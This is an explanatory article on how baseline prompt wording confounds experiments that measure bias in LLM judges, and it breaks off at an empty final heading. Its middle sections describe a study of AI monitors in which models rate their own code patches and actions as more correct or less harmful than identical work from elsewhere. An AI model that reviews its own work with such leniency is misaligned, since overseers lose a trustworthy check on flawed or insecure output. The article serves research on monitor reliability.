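# Neutral prompt framings as controls in LLM judging experiments: "another model wrote this" and "judge this fairly"

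## Why the wording of a baseline matters

Developers now use large language models (LLMs) as judges to mark answers, rank chatbots, review code and check what other AI systems are about to do. Researchers who suspect an LLM judge of some bias usually run it under two prompts, one that contains the suspected cause and a baseline that leaves it out. But the wording of the baseline can also change the verdict. Phrases such as "another model wrote this" or "judge this fairly" are attempts at a neutral framing, a baseline phrase that doesn't affect the judgment, but researchers need to test whether a given phrase is neutral.

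### The judge and the two-condition experiment

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of computer code, writes the set-up as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the task, r is the response or responses under judgment, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ is the way of joining these pieces into one prompt. The verdict, J, can be a score for one response, a choice between two, or a decision such as whether to approve, block or escalate a code change, as in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026).

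The rest of this section uses one example, adapted from their prompts. A judge sees a code patch (a small change meant to fix a bug) and rates its correctness from 1 to 10. In one condition the prompt asks for a rating of "your patch", and in the baseline it asks for a rating of "a proposed patch". The patch is identical in both, so p and r stay fixed and only q changes. If the average rating is 7.0 for "your patch" and 6.2 for "a proposed patch", the difference is 0.8, and a reader might conclude that the judge is more lenient toward its own work.

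That conclusion needs a further step, because the 0.8 has several possible sources:

observed difference = attribution effect + (other words in the "your patch" prompt − other words in the baseline) + noise

The experimenter wants to measure the attribution effect, which is the change in score caused by telling the judge that it is the author. The measured difference in scores also includes the effect of everything else that differs between the prompts, plus noise, which is whatever would change if the same prompts were run again. For example, "proposed" marks a patch as tentative, while "your" does not. If tentative work is scored more strictly, the baseline drops and the judge appears to favour itself even if authorship has no effect on its scores.

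Careful editing cannot change one attribute of a prompt and leave everything else the same. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on experiments that change one attribute in a prompt, points out that even a one-word swap of a patient's gender also shifts vocabulary, grammar and word statistics. The edit to the text is exact, but its effect on how the model reads the prompt is not limited to gender.

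An edit to a prompt can also change what the model assumes about things the prompt never mentions. Gui and Toubia (2023) found this with simulated shoppers in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), when the prompt gave a price of $8 instead of $5, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. Stating those prices in the prompt prevents this but makes them artificially prominent. A judging experiment may face the same tradeoff, because a sentence that specifies the author also draws the judge's attention to authorship.

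(The sum is a simplification in one respect. Attribution may matter more under a stern prompt than under a relaxed one, and then there is no single attribution effect, only an average over the wordings somebody tried.)

### How one sentence creates, hides or reverses a bias

The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose the patch scores 6.0 under a bare prompt, the "your patch" prompt adds only the attribution, and there is no noise.

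| Invented baseline sentence | Attribution effect | Effect of the baseline's other words | Score as "your patch" | Baseline score | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check this proposed patch carefully." | 0 | −0.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 | +0.8 |
| "Here is the finished patch." | +0.8 | +0.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| "Here is the finished patch, ready to merge." | +0.8 | +1.4 | 6.8 | 7.4 | −0.6 |

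The experimenter sees only the last three columns. The "check carefully" sentence makes an unbiased judge look biased. "Finished patch" hides a real bias, and "ready to merge" makes the judge seem harder on itself than on others. A badly chosen baseline can hide a real bias as easily as it can create a false alarm, although the false alarm is the usual worry.

Trying other baseline sentences would expose these problems. Replacing "Check this proposed patch carefully" with "Here is a patch" removes the spurious +0.8, and replacing "Here is the finished patch" with the same sentence reveals the hidden +0.8. This suggests a testable distinction between a real bias, which keeps its sign and roughly its size when both prompts express the same contrast in other words, and a phrasing artifact, which appears under one phrase and disappears under another that means the same. Many actual results will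 be mixtures, say +0.8 under one wording and +0.3 under the next, and how many wordings one needs before trusting the average is a statistical question.

The weak point in these definitions is the phrase "means the same". "Another model wrote this" and "judge this fairly" could both serve as neutral framings, but they are not paraphrases. If scores differ between them, the judge may simply be responding to different information.

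A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the feature under test, such as "You wrote this patch" and "Another model wrote this patch", which limits the possible causes of a difference in score. If the second prompt were instead "Please assess the following proposed change objectively", the stated author, length, register and instruction would all change, and any of them could explain the difference. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs of questions to isolate wording, and found that changing it shifted the verdicts of all 14 judges tested.

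Even a perfect minimal pair measures only the difference between two conditions. If "you wrote this" scores a point above "another model wrote this", the self-label may have raised the score, the other-label may have lowered it, or both. A blind condition, with no information about the author in the prompt, provides the missing reference point. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiment around this condition. Ten judges first scored sets of story ingredients without labels, then scored items labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", so each labelled score could be compared with a blind score from the same judge.

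### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a judge's answers differ when the same prompt runs again. Experimenters commonly try to remove it by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero, but this helps less than one would expect. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the run unchanged. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

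Other judges are steadier. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each, also at temperature zero, with a mean flip rate of 6.4%. It was unanimous on 80% of the pairs, and all the disagreement came from the ten close calls. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports an easier case, in which eight verdicts were collected on each of 774 agent runs and were unanimous for 91.1% of them. The noise floor evidently depends on both the judge and the task, so rerunning one's own prompts is better than borrowing a figure from another paper.

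In the patch example, a count of changed verdicts therefore means little by itself. If 20% of approvals flip between "your patch" and "a proposed patch", rerunning either prompt might flip as many with a judge as unsteady as Yorke's. Average scores are safer, since random flips in opposite directions largely cancel over many items.

Random variation can also look like an effect of wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary judges that each pick candidate A half the time overall. The first picks at random under every prompt, so wording has no effect on it. The second always picks A under half of the prompts and always picks B under the rest, so wording fully determines its choice. With only a few calls per prompt, the two are hard to tell apart, because the random judge's results also differ from prompt to prompt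 by chance.

To measure the error, Feng and colleagues gave byte-identical prompts different labels, so that the true effect of "wording" was zero. With two calls per prompt and candidate order, the ordinary estimate of how far verdicts spread between prompts was .0406 for a Qwen model. A correction that compares only separate calls reduced it to −.0053. On another panel, Qwen had looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3, mostly because its verdicts were noisier, and the same correction reversed the ranking.

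Researchers often set the temperature to zero, which makes a judge more repeatable, but its verdicts may still depend on the wording. In their temperature experiment, lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from .354 to .006, while the corrected wording effect rose from .011 to .054. They suggest one possible mechanism, which is that randomness hides the judge's slight lean under each wording at a high temperature, whereas at zero the judge follows that lean every time.

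*JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for the noise floor by comparing a judge's agreement with itself across rewordings to its agreement with itself on repeats of the same prompt. Over 880 items and 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the ordinal task and by at most 0.057 on the others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise treats run-to-run instability, systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt and disagreement between judges as separate kinds of unreliability. In its data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to recover the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

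### Where the worry came from

Concern about wording predates most of the work on LLM judges. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the words of each task fixed and varied only the layout, such as colons, spaces, capitals and the numbering of options. Over 53 tasks and ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy. The largest gap, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with some 6.5 million test instances. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. Human checkers rejected between a tenth and a sixth of the machine-written paraphrases, which shows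 that experimenters also need to check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

These are old and mostly small models, and part of the effect came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid answer-matching had marked correct answers wrong whenever a prompt led a model to phrase them differently. For Gemma-2 on a science quiz, the standard deviation across 12 prompts fell from 0.28 with rigid matching to 0.005 when an LLM judge marked the answers. This is a strong correction to the early numbers, but it is little evidence that judges are insensitive to their own prompts, because Hua and colleagues reworded the questions put to the models being tested, and their judge had the correct answer. A judge that rates a patch without an answer key could be swayed far more.

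*Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) is the study closest to the present problem. It defines a methodological artifact as a systematic error caused by the research technique rather than the thing studied; a phrasing artifact is one caused by the choice of words. Brucks and Toubia showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of two sets was closer to the third, the reference set. Each triplet appeared in 32 prompts, one for each combination of five two-way choices: letters or symbols as labels, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, "closer" or "farther", and an explanation or none. The 180 triplets gave 5,760 observations.

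An unbiased responder would pick the first-listed option half the time, but GPT-4 picked it 63.21% of the time. When the options were labeled with letters, it chose B over C 74.27% of the time. The most biased prompt was an ordinary-looking question about whether B or C is closer to A, and GPT-4 answered B 91.67% of the time. Changing only "farther" to "closer" raised the share of first-listed answers from 56.37% to 70.36%.

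Brucks and Toubia also tried to neutralise the problem by telling GPT-4 that they had randomised the order and labels, but almost nothing changed. When they gave Llama 3.1 the same sentence, its preference for the first option became a stronger preference for the second, so a sentence that sounds procedural introduced a new bias.

They conclude that no neutral prompt exists, and they recommend averaging over many. Taking the majority answer across all 32 prompts brought GPT-4 to 50.01%, almost exactly the 50% expected of an unbiased responder. This remedy only partly works for authorship. A balanced design cancels the effects of order and labels because they have exact opposites, but no phrase is the exact opposite of "a proposed patch", and nobody knows beforehand what score an unbiased judge would give. Averaging over baseline phrases is still sensible, but the result depends on which phrases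 the experimenter thought of.

### What a control phrase is for

The choice of baseline also depends on what the wording is meant to do. "Here is a patch" leaves out the author, so it serves as the blind condition for testing whether "you wrote this" changes anything compared with saying nothing about authorship. Saying nothing is not quite neutral, since the judge may still guess at an author from the style of the code or the layout of the conversation.

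Telling the judge that "another model wrote this patch" is itself an attribution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the patch scores 6.0 when judged blind, 6.5 when labeled as the judge's own, and 5.5 when labeled as another model's. The self-attribution effect is then 0.5 relative to the blind baseline and 1.0 relative to the other-model baseline. Both figures are correct, but two papers that each reported only one of them would seem to disagree.

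"Judge this fairly" is about as short and direct as "you wrote this patch", so it can control for the presence of an extra sentence without saying who wrote the patch. But it is also an instruction, and a judge may follow it. Rotating "another model wrote this", "objectively judge this" and "judge this fairly" through one baseline, as Khullar and colleagues did, changes what the baseline controls for from one prompt to the next.

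## Three baseline phrases in a study of self-attribution

Khullar and colleagues rotated the three phrases as a side check in a study of AI monitors, which are models that review an AI system's code or actions and flag problems. Developers often let a model monitor its own work, for instance by asking a coding agent whether the patch it has just written is ready to merge. The study tested whether a model is more lenient toward a patch that appears to be its own. Much of the evidence is a difference in scores between prompts, so the researchers also had to check that the wording of the baseline hadn't caused it.

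### How the prompts imply authorship

A chat with an LLM alternates between user turns, which contain what a person or program sends, and assistant turns, which contain the model's replies. An experimenter can therefore imply that the model wrote something by placing it in an assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues compare three formats and include the prompts for rating a patch's correctness in their appendix.

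| Format | Where the patch stands | Wording of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In the user turn of a new conversation | "Here is a proposed code patch addressing the issue below", followed by a request to rate "the patch" |
| Same turn | In the assistant turn that also contains the rating | "Generate a code patch that addresses the issue below", followed by a request to rate "your patch" |
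| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | "Now rate the correctness of the above patch" |

All three use the same rubric, from 1–2 for a fundamentally wrong patch to 9–10 for one that should pass every test, and ask for a brief explanation. For the previous-turn format, the experimenters prefilled a patch, inserting it as if the model had just replied with it. For the same-turn format, they used patches from runs that had not asked for a rating, and they note that this may make the effect smaller than in real use.

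The two self-attribution formats differ in wording as well as layout. The same-turn prompt contains the word "your", so it combines explicit and implicit attribution. The previous-turn prompt suggests an author only through the patch's position.

Their results cover ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. All date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may respond differently to the same words.

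### What the judges rated

The code-correctness setting uses SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues kept issues that a weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve, because a judge can't show much leniency if nearly every patch is correct. Each model received each issue with its repository and wrote one patch. The study then compared the ratings with whether each patch passed the tests.

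AUROC measures how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. In both self-attribution formats, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.99 on patches from elsewhere. On its own patches, it reached 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. In the same-turn format, it therefore misordered about one pair in nine for its own patches, compared with about one in a hundred for patches from elsewhere.

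GPT-5's ratings of its own patches suggest how this happens. Self-attribution raised the scores of failing patches more than those of working ones, which brought the two groups' scores closer together. A baseline phrase that made a judge one point stricter on every patch would change the average rating but not the AUROC, because the patches would stay in the same order. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 also compares two sets of patches under one format, so it doesn't depend on a baseline phrase.

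The average shifts in ratings depend more on the choice of baseline phrase, because they are calculated by subtracting a baseline score. Khullar and colleagues report such shifts for correctness, the security risk of code, agents that operate a computer or an email account, essays, and multiple-choice questions.

In the essay setting, judges rated how harmful a piece of writing was from 0 to 10. The scenarios came from Hendrycks Ethics, a benchmark of moral judgment, and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Judges saw the same essay under a neutral framing and under self-attribution. An earlier workshop draft of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), has the most detailed figures. According to its summary table, 48.4% of essay ratings moved in the judge's favour in the same-turn format and 26.6% moved against it. In the previous-turn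 format the shares were 57.3% and 14.6%. (The running text of the draft gives lower figures, about a quarter of cases for the same-turn format and a third for the previous-turn format, and doesn't explain the gap.)

For open-ended factual questions, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that models raised the correctness score of their own answers in 34.1% of cases, lowered it in 15.9% and left the rest unchanged. The average gain was 0.97 points out of 10. The draft reports no repeat runs of identical prompts, so some of these changes may be noise, but noise alone should move scores up about as often as down, and upward changes were about twice as common.

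The multiple-choice setting has its own control. A model rates every option, chooses one, then rates them all again. Choosing an option might raise its rating simply because the choice draws attention to it. If so, any option the experimenters filled in as the answer would gain about as much. Khullar and colleagues therefore count only the additional gain for the option the model picked itself.

The workshop draft reports that, under this procedure, 65.0% of same-turn correctness ratings moved in the model's favour and 29.9% moved against it. The models also became highly confident after answering a batch of questions that had no valid answer. This is useful evidence because they could not have become confident by working out the answer, as they might with an answerable question. The multiple-choice results on harmfulness are less reliable. In the same-turn format, 70.4% of ratings shifted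 in the model's favour, but in the previous-turn format 48.0% shifted in its favour and 40.8% against it, and the three percentages in that row of the table add up to 104.

### The rotation of phrases

Khullar and colleagues tried three variations of the baseline prompt ("another model wrote this", "objectively judge this" and "judge this fairly") to check that their results did not depend on one phrasing. They report "only minor changes" and say they kept the variation closest to the same-turn and previous-turn prompts.

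This was a sensible check, and many experiments on LLM judges include nothing like it. However, the paper reports it in too little detail for readers to judge how much it shows. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the scores under each phrase, so readers can't tell which phrase was strictest or whether the ten models agreed. Khullar's personal web page links to the project's code, which may contain the exact prompts.

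The paper also doesn't specify which settings the check covered. The workshop draft gives the three phrases as an example of what the experimenters did "for open-ended baseline conditions", which would include essays and free-form answers. The 2026 paper drops that limit without listing the additional settings. The original limit made some sense, because "another model wrote this" fits an essay but hardly fits a list of options the judge is about to choose from. If the experimenters did extend the check to multiple-choice questions or computer use, they must have adapted the phrase, which would make it a new framing.

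Even "rotated" has two possible meanings. The experimenters may have shown every item under all three phrases, or they may have given each item just one phrase in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 600 essays and that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If each phrase gets 200 different essays, the standard error of the difference between two phrases is

2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2 points,

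so a real difference of 0.3 could easily pass for chance. If every essay appears under every phrase, the experimenter can subtract the two ratings of the same essay. With a standard deviation of 1 point for those differences, the standard error falls to 1/√600, or about 0.04, and a difference of 0.3 would be obvious. "Only minor changes" is much stronger evidence under the second design.

The most serious omission is a threshold for "minor", because the effects under study are themselves small in some settings. Both versions of the study list each model's average shift in harmfulness rating for the essays. Four of the ten shifts are smaller than half a point: 0.10 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.15 for GPT-5-mini, 0.41 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.1. At the other end, Gemma 3 shifted by 2.42 points. A half-point change caused by a different baseline phrase could fairly be called minor for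 Gemma 3, but it would be larger than the whole effect for the other four models.

(The direction of these shifts is also uncertain. The list labels positive numbers as favouring the model and negative numbers as self-critical, which would make seven of the ten models harsher on average toward essays presented as their own. That is hard to square with the draft's statement that self-attribution lowers harmfulness ratings overall. The numbers fit that statement better as plain changes in the rating, with a negative number meaning "less harmful", but then the labels are backwards.)

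The abstract of *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* compares self-attributed actions with the same actions "supposedly written by another model", while its conclusion compares them with content under "neutral framing". In the 2026 paper, the default baseline is an unlabeled proposal, and the printed code-correctness prompt contains none of the three phrases. The size of the bias can depend on the baseline. The draft refers readers to an appendix for the full prompts, but that appendix only explains the error bars and how to read the heatmaps.

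### Why the closest wording is a good choice

If three baselines give similar scores, an experimenter could report any of them or average all three. Khullar and colleagues chose the one most similar to the self-attribution prompts. This is a good rule for building a minimal pair, because the effect of words that both prompts share mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

For example, the previous-turn prompt says "Now rate the correctness of the above patch". If the baseline says "Objectively judge this patch", only the baseline tells the judge how to judge. Any strictness the word "objectively" produces then looks like leniency toward the judge's own work. A baseline that presents the patch in a user turn and then makes the same request as the previous-turn prompt avoids this, because almost nothing changes except the patch's location.

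Another advantage of the rule is that it doesn't depend on the results. An experimenter who chose the baseline by its results would exaggerate the bias by picking the largest difference or understate it by picking the smallest. An outsider can check similarity of wording by reading the prompts. Choosing the closest wording before looking at any scores would be better still, though Khullar and colleagues seem to have compared the variations first.

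The printed prompts could be more closely matched. The baseline says "Please" where the previous-turn prompt says "Now". It calls the patch "proposed", and it explains the ends of the scale as "completely incorrect" and "fully correct", which the self-attribution prompts don't do. Probably none of these differences matters much alone. But "proposed" could make a judge stricter, as in the earlier example, and the scale labels could change how readily it gives a 9 or a 10. It would have been easy to remove them from one prompt or add them to the others.

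A close match also can't replace the rotation of baseline phrases, because matching removes stray differences from one comparison but doesn't show whether the result holds with other phrases. Ideally, a study would do both, with a matched self-attribution prompt for every baseline phrase.

### Stating the author outright

In a separate test, Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline format, with an insecure patch in the user turn, and varied only the explicit attribution. One prompt described the action as the judge's own, one described it as another model's, and one gave no author. A given model's average harmfulness ratings under the three prompts were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. When the patch was in the judge's own assistant turn, the ratings were well below all three.

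They conclude that implicit attribution drives the bias and that explicit statements of authorship don't reliably produce it. For insecure code, this seems right. The test changes the statement of authorship but keeps the layout and patches the same, so it isolates the statement's effect much better than comparing the same-turn prompt with the baseline would. Explicit statements may be unreliable partly because the models give little weight to a bare claim about who wrote something. If the patches were the judge's own, as in the rest of that setting, the claim that another model wrote them was also false.

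The test fills part of the gap left by the rotation. It compares an explicit attribution with no attribution, so it roughly bounds the effect of "another model wrote this", but not of "objectively judge this" or "judge this fairly", which don't mention authorship. It also covers only insecure patches, so it can't show that an other-model label is equally harmless on an essay about a moral dilemma.

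Half a point may also not be negligible. Chae and colleagues found that their self- and other-labels alone moved scores by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, which they treat as a bias. The ratings in the explicit-attribution test are tightly clustered only compared with the much larger drop under implicit attribution. An uncertainty of up to half a point in the baseline is tolerable for studying that drop, but it might not be for studying a smaller effect with the same prompts.

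### Only the baseline was reworded

The rotation changed only the baseline phrase. Every comparison used the same few self-attribution prompts, so any quirk in their wording carried over into all of them. Leaving noise aside, the observed difference is again a + u − v, where a is the attribution effect, u is the effect of the other words in the self-attribution prompt, and v is the effect of the baseline phrase. Rotating the phrases changes v but not u. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.3, u is 0.5, and the three phrases have effects of 0, 0.1 and −0.1. The measured differences are then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. They look stable and average 0.8, but 0.5 of that comes from the other words in the self-attribution prompt. The check would also miss any effect that the three baseline phrases share. If all of them made the judge 0.4 points stricter, for example because any added remark about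 judging does so, the three differences would still agree with each other.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that u is not the main cause of the bias in code. Ratings become more lenient under both the same-turn and previous-turn prompts, even though their wording differs, but this is a weak test because the layout changes too. In the explicit-attribution test, moving "your" into a baseline-style prompt has little effect, so this word is unlikely to be the cause of the same-turn result. The comparison of each judge's own output with other models' output is more important. In it, the prompts stay the same and the leniency often disappears.

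The essay results have less support because the essays in the main comparison were off-policy, the average shifts were under half a point for several models, and the explicit-attribution test didn't cover essays. The workshop draft describes rotating the baseline phrases in this setting, where that check is most needed. Khullar and colleagues could have shown whether the small shifts persist when the wording of both the baseline and self-attribution prompts changes by using three matched self-attribution prompts and tabulating the scores for each phrase.

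## When "another language model" changes the score

Khullar and colleagues found that a plain statement of authorship made little difference when the item was an insecure patch. Chae and colleagues found that a similar statement did change the scores judges gave to sets of story ingredients. They also had each judge score the sets blind, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the words "your own selection" from the effect of "another language model". On average, about two thirds of a judge's apparent leniency toward itself came from "another language model", a phrase an experimenter might have chosen as a harmless baseline.

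### Judging a choice instead of a text

A judge scoring an essay may respond to its style, and may favour a style like its own. To take style out of the experiment, Chae and colleagues had ten models choose from a fixed list of 200 constraints. Each constraint is a ready-made sentence specifying an event, a character, a setting or a stylistic feature of a story. *Narrative Landscape* (2026), which uses a pool of this kind, divides each of the four elements into five categories of ten constraints. In each run, a model picked the 20 constraints it considered most useful for a single story. Thirty runs per model gave 300 sets, and the models wrote no stories from them.

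The sentences in a set therefore read the same whichever model chose them, but the choices still differ. Two sets from GPT-5.5 share, on average, 40.5% of their combined constraints, compared with 5.4% for random picks and 7.2% for Mistral Large 3. A simple classifier that compared each set with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So a judge could in principle recognise its own sets by the constraints chosen, though not by the wording.

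The same ten models then served as judges and scored the sets from 1 to 7 on four criteria:

- originality: whether the set breaks with familiar story patterns
- coherence: whether the constraints can all belong to one story
- dimensionality: whether the constraints depend on each other for their meaning
- tellability: whether the story would have a point worth telling

Nobody checked these scores against human ratings. That would be a serious gap in a study of story quality, but it matters less here, because the question is whether the same judge applies the same criteria differently under different labels.

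### Scores without a label

In the blind experiment, each of the ten judges scored all 300 sets three times, for a total of 9,000 runs. Seven judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own sets and 3.79 for the rest. But nearly every other judge also gave Kimi K2.6's sets high scores, so the gap may simply mean that Kimi K2.6 chose well.

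To separate these explanations, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

score = β₀ + β_S · is_self + (1 | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection)

A score is an overall average (β₀), plus a bonus (β_S) if the judge is rating its own set, plus adjustments for how generous the judge is, how well the selector (the model that chose the set) usually scores, and the particular set. These adjustments, shown in brackets, are called random intercepts. They give each judge, selector and set its own starting level, so that a generous judge or a good set isn't mistaken for self-preference.

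The bonus was 0.181 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every criterion and so hardly distinguished between sets. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears once quality and severity are controlled, but their robustness check supports a weaker conclusion. When they kept all ten judges and let the size of the bonus vary between them, it varied considerably, and the 95% interval for the average ran from −0.08 to 0.44, which is compatible with either no average preference or a moderate one.

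### Adding the labels

The labeled experiment varies the true source of a set and the source stated in the prompt independently. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one set the judge had chosen and one that another model had chosen. The judge's blind scores for the two sets had to be within 0.25 points overall and within 1 point on each criterion. The judge then saw each set on its own under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Ten judges, 40 pairs, four combinations of source and label, and three repeats make 4,800 runs. No label named a specific model, so the reputation of particular models could not affect the result.

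The statistical model for this experiment is

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + (1 | judge) + (1 | selection)

Here β_L is the change in score when the label switches from "another language model" to "your own selection", and β_A is the change when the true source switches in the same way. The interaction, β_LA, measures whether the self-label has a different effect on sets that the judge actually chose.

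The label effect was +0.43 points and was positive on every criterion, from +0.29 for coherence to +0.57 for dimensionality. The other two effects were close to zero and not significant on any criterion. In the plain averages, sets from the two true sources scored 4.92 and 4.91 with the self-label and 4.50 and 4.48 with the other-label, so a false label had about the same effect as a true one.

The researchers deliberately paired sets that the judge scored alike, so the near-zero effect of the true source mainly confirms that the matching worked. The interaction is more informative, because it could differ from zero even with matched sets.

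One technical weakness is that this model gives each judge its own severity but assumes the label affects every judge equally. Chae and colleagues relaxed that kind of assumption for the blind experiment but not for this one. A rough calculation from their per-judge results suggests doing so here wouldn't change the conclusion. If we treat the ten judges as a sample of ten, the average gap between the labels is still 0.43, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.55, and the gap is positive for every judge.

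### One set of scores, two findings

The +0.43 compares one label with the other. To find out which label was responsible, Chae and colleagues subtracted each judge's blind scores from its labeled scores. The first two columns of figures below show their results, and the last shows the difference between those columns, which an experimenter would have reported with "another language model" as the baseline.

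| Judge | "Your own selection", relative to blind | "Another language model", relative to blind | Self-label minus other-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.131 | −0.523 | +0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | +0.641 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 | +0.619 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 | +0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 | +0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | +0.342 |
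| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | +0.321 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | +0.321 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | +0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | +0.192 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. With "another language model" as the baseline, it seems to favour itself by 0.32 points. With the blind baseline, the difference is −0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero, so it shows no detectable self-bias. Both comparisons use the same judge, sets and self-label.

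For Llama 4 Maverick, the sign flips. It scores sets labeled as its own 0.19 points higher than sets labeled as another model's, but 0.19 points lower than sets with no label. A paper with one baseline would call it lenient toward itself and a paper with the other would call it self-critical. (It is also one of the two judges that barely distinguished between sets, so not much should rest on it.)

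The choice of baseline hardly matters for Claude Opus 4.7. Its self-bias is 0.30 against the other-label prompt and 0.28 against the blind prompt, because the words "another language model" left its scores almost unchanged. An experimenter who tested the phrase only on this judge would reasonably call it neutral, but it is not neutral for GPT-5.5.

Using the other-label prompt as the baseline also distorts comparisons between judges. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look about equally biased when measured against it, but when measured against the blind prompt, one has a bias of about a quarter of a point and the other has none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the largest self-bias of the ten judges with the blind baseline but only the sixth largest with the other-label baseline.

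Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label raised scores by 0.15 points and the other-label lowered them by 0.28. Because "another language model" can change the score, it is an experimental treatment and a poor substitute for giving no attribution. An experimenter may still have good reason to use it. If a review tool always includes the code's author in the judge's prompt, its developer needs to know the gap between the two labels. But a paper that reports this gap as leniency toward the judge's own work may be describing strictness toward work attributed to others.

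### The missing sentence without an author

The last argument relies on the blind prompt being a fair reference point, and there are two reasons to doubt that it is.

The labeled prompts contain more than a label. The blind prompt introduces "a selection of 20 narrative constraints (chosen from a larger pool)". The labeled prompt adds that the pool had 200 constraints, and that the selection was "made earlier as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". A judge might go easier on a set after reading that somebody found it useful, or it might hold the set to a higher standard. Call the effect of these extra words c, the effect of the self-label s and the effect of the other-label o. Then

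self-labeled score − blind score = s + c

other-labeled score − blind score = o + c

self-labeled score − other-labeled score = s − o

The extra words cancel in the last line, so they don't affect the +0.43, but they do affect how it divides into a bonus and a penalty. If c were −0.07, the average judge would have a bonus and a penalty of about 0.21 each. If c were −0.28, the words "another language model" would have no average effect, and the self-label would account for the whole gap. If c were −0.34 for GPT-5.5, that judge would change from marking others down to marking itself up. Llama 4 Maverick's lower scores under both labels could also come from the extra words.

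A placebo sentence would have measured c. It would repeat the opening of the labeled prompt, including the pool size and the remark about usefulness, and omit only the words identifying whose selection it is. Popov (2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*) put author labels in filenames, using names of people and models as well as a label with no author, "_v2". The "_v2" label is the right kind of control, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

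An experimenter who uses the whole other-label sentence as a baseline gets lower scores from most judges than with the bare prompt, whichever words are responsible. But the experimenter needs the placebo to claim that judges penalise text because another model wrote it.

The other problem is that the researchers used the blind scores both to choose which sets to pair and as the baseline for the labeled scores, which can cause regression to the mean. Kimi K2.6, for example, usually scored other models' sets more than a point below its own, so to find a match for one of its own sets, the researchers needed another model's set with an unusually high score. Some of these sets were good, but others had scored high by chance in their three blind runs, and their scores would drop under either label when the judge scored them again. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences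 studies*, a methods paper on comparing changes between groups, warns that because of regression to the mean, matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

The distortion is probably small, because each blind score averages three runs and four criteria. The near-zero effect of the true source is only partly reassuring, because some judges had scored their own sets above other models' and some below, and errors in opposite directions would cancel in the average. The +0.43 is unaffected, because every set appears under both labels. Only the first two columns of the table could be distorted. Collecting fresh blind scores for the chosen pairs alongside the labeled ones would have removed the problem, but would have required 2,400 more runs.

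There is also less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Each judge had 40 pairs but only 30 sets of its own to draw on, so some sets appear in several pairs.

### Research proposals

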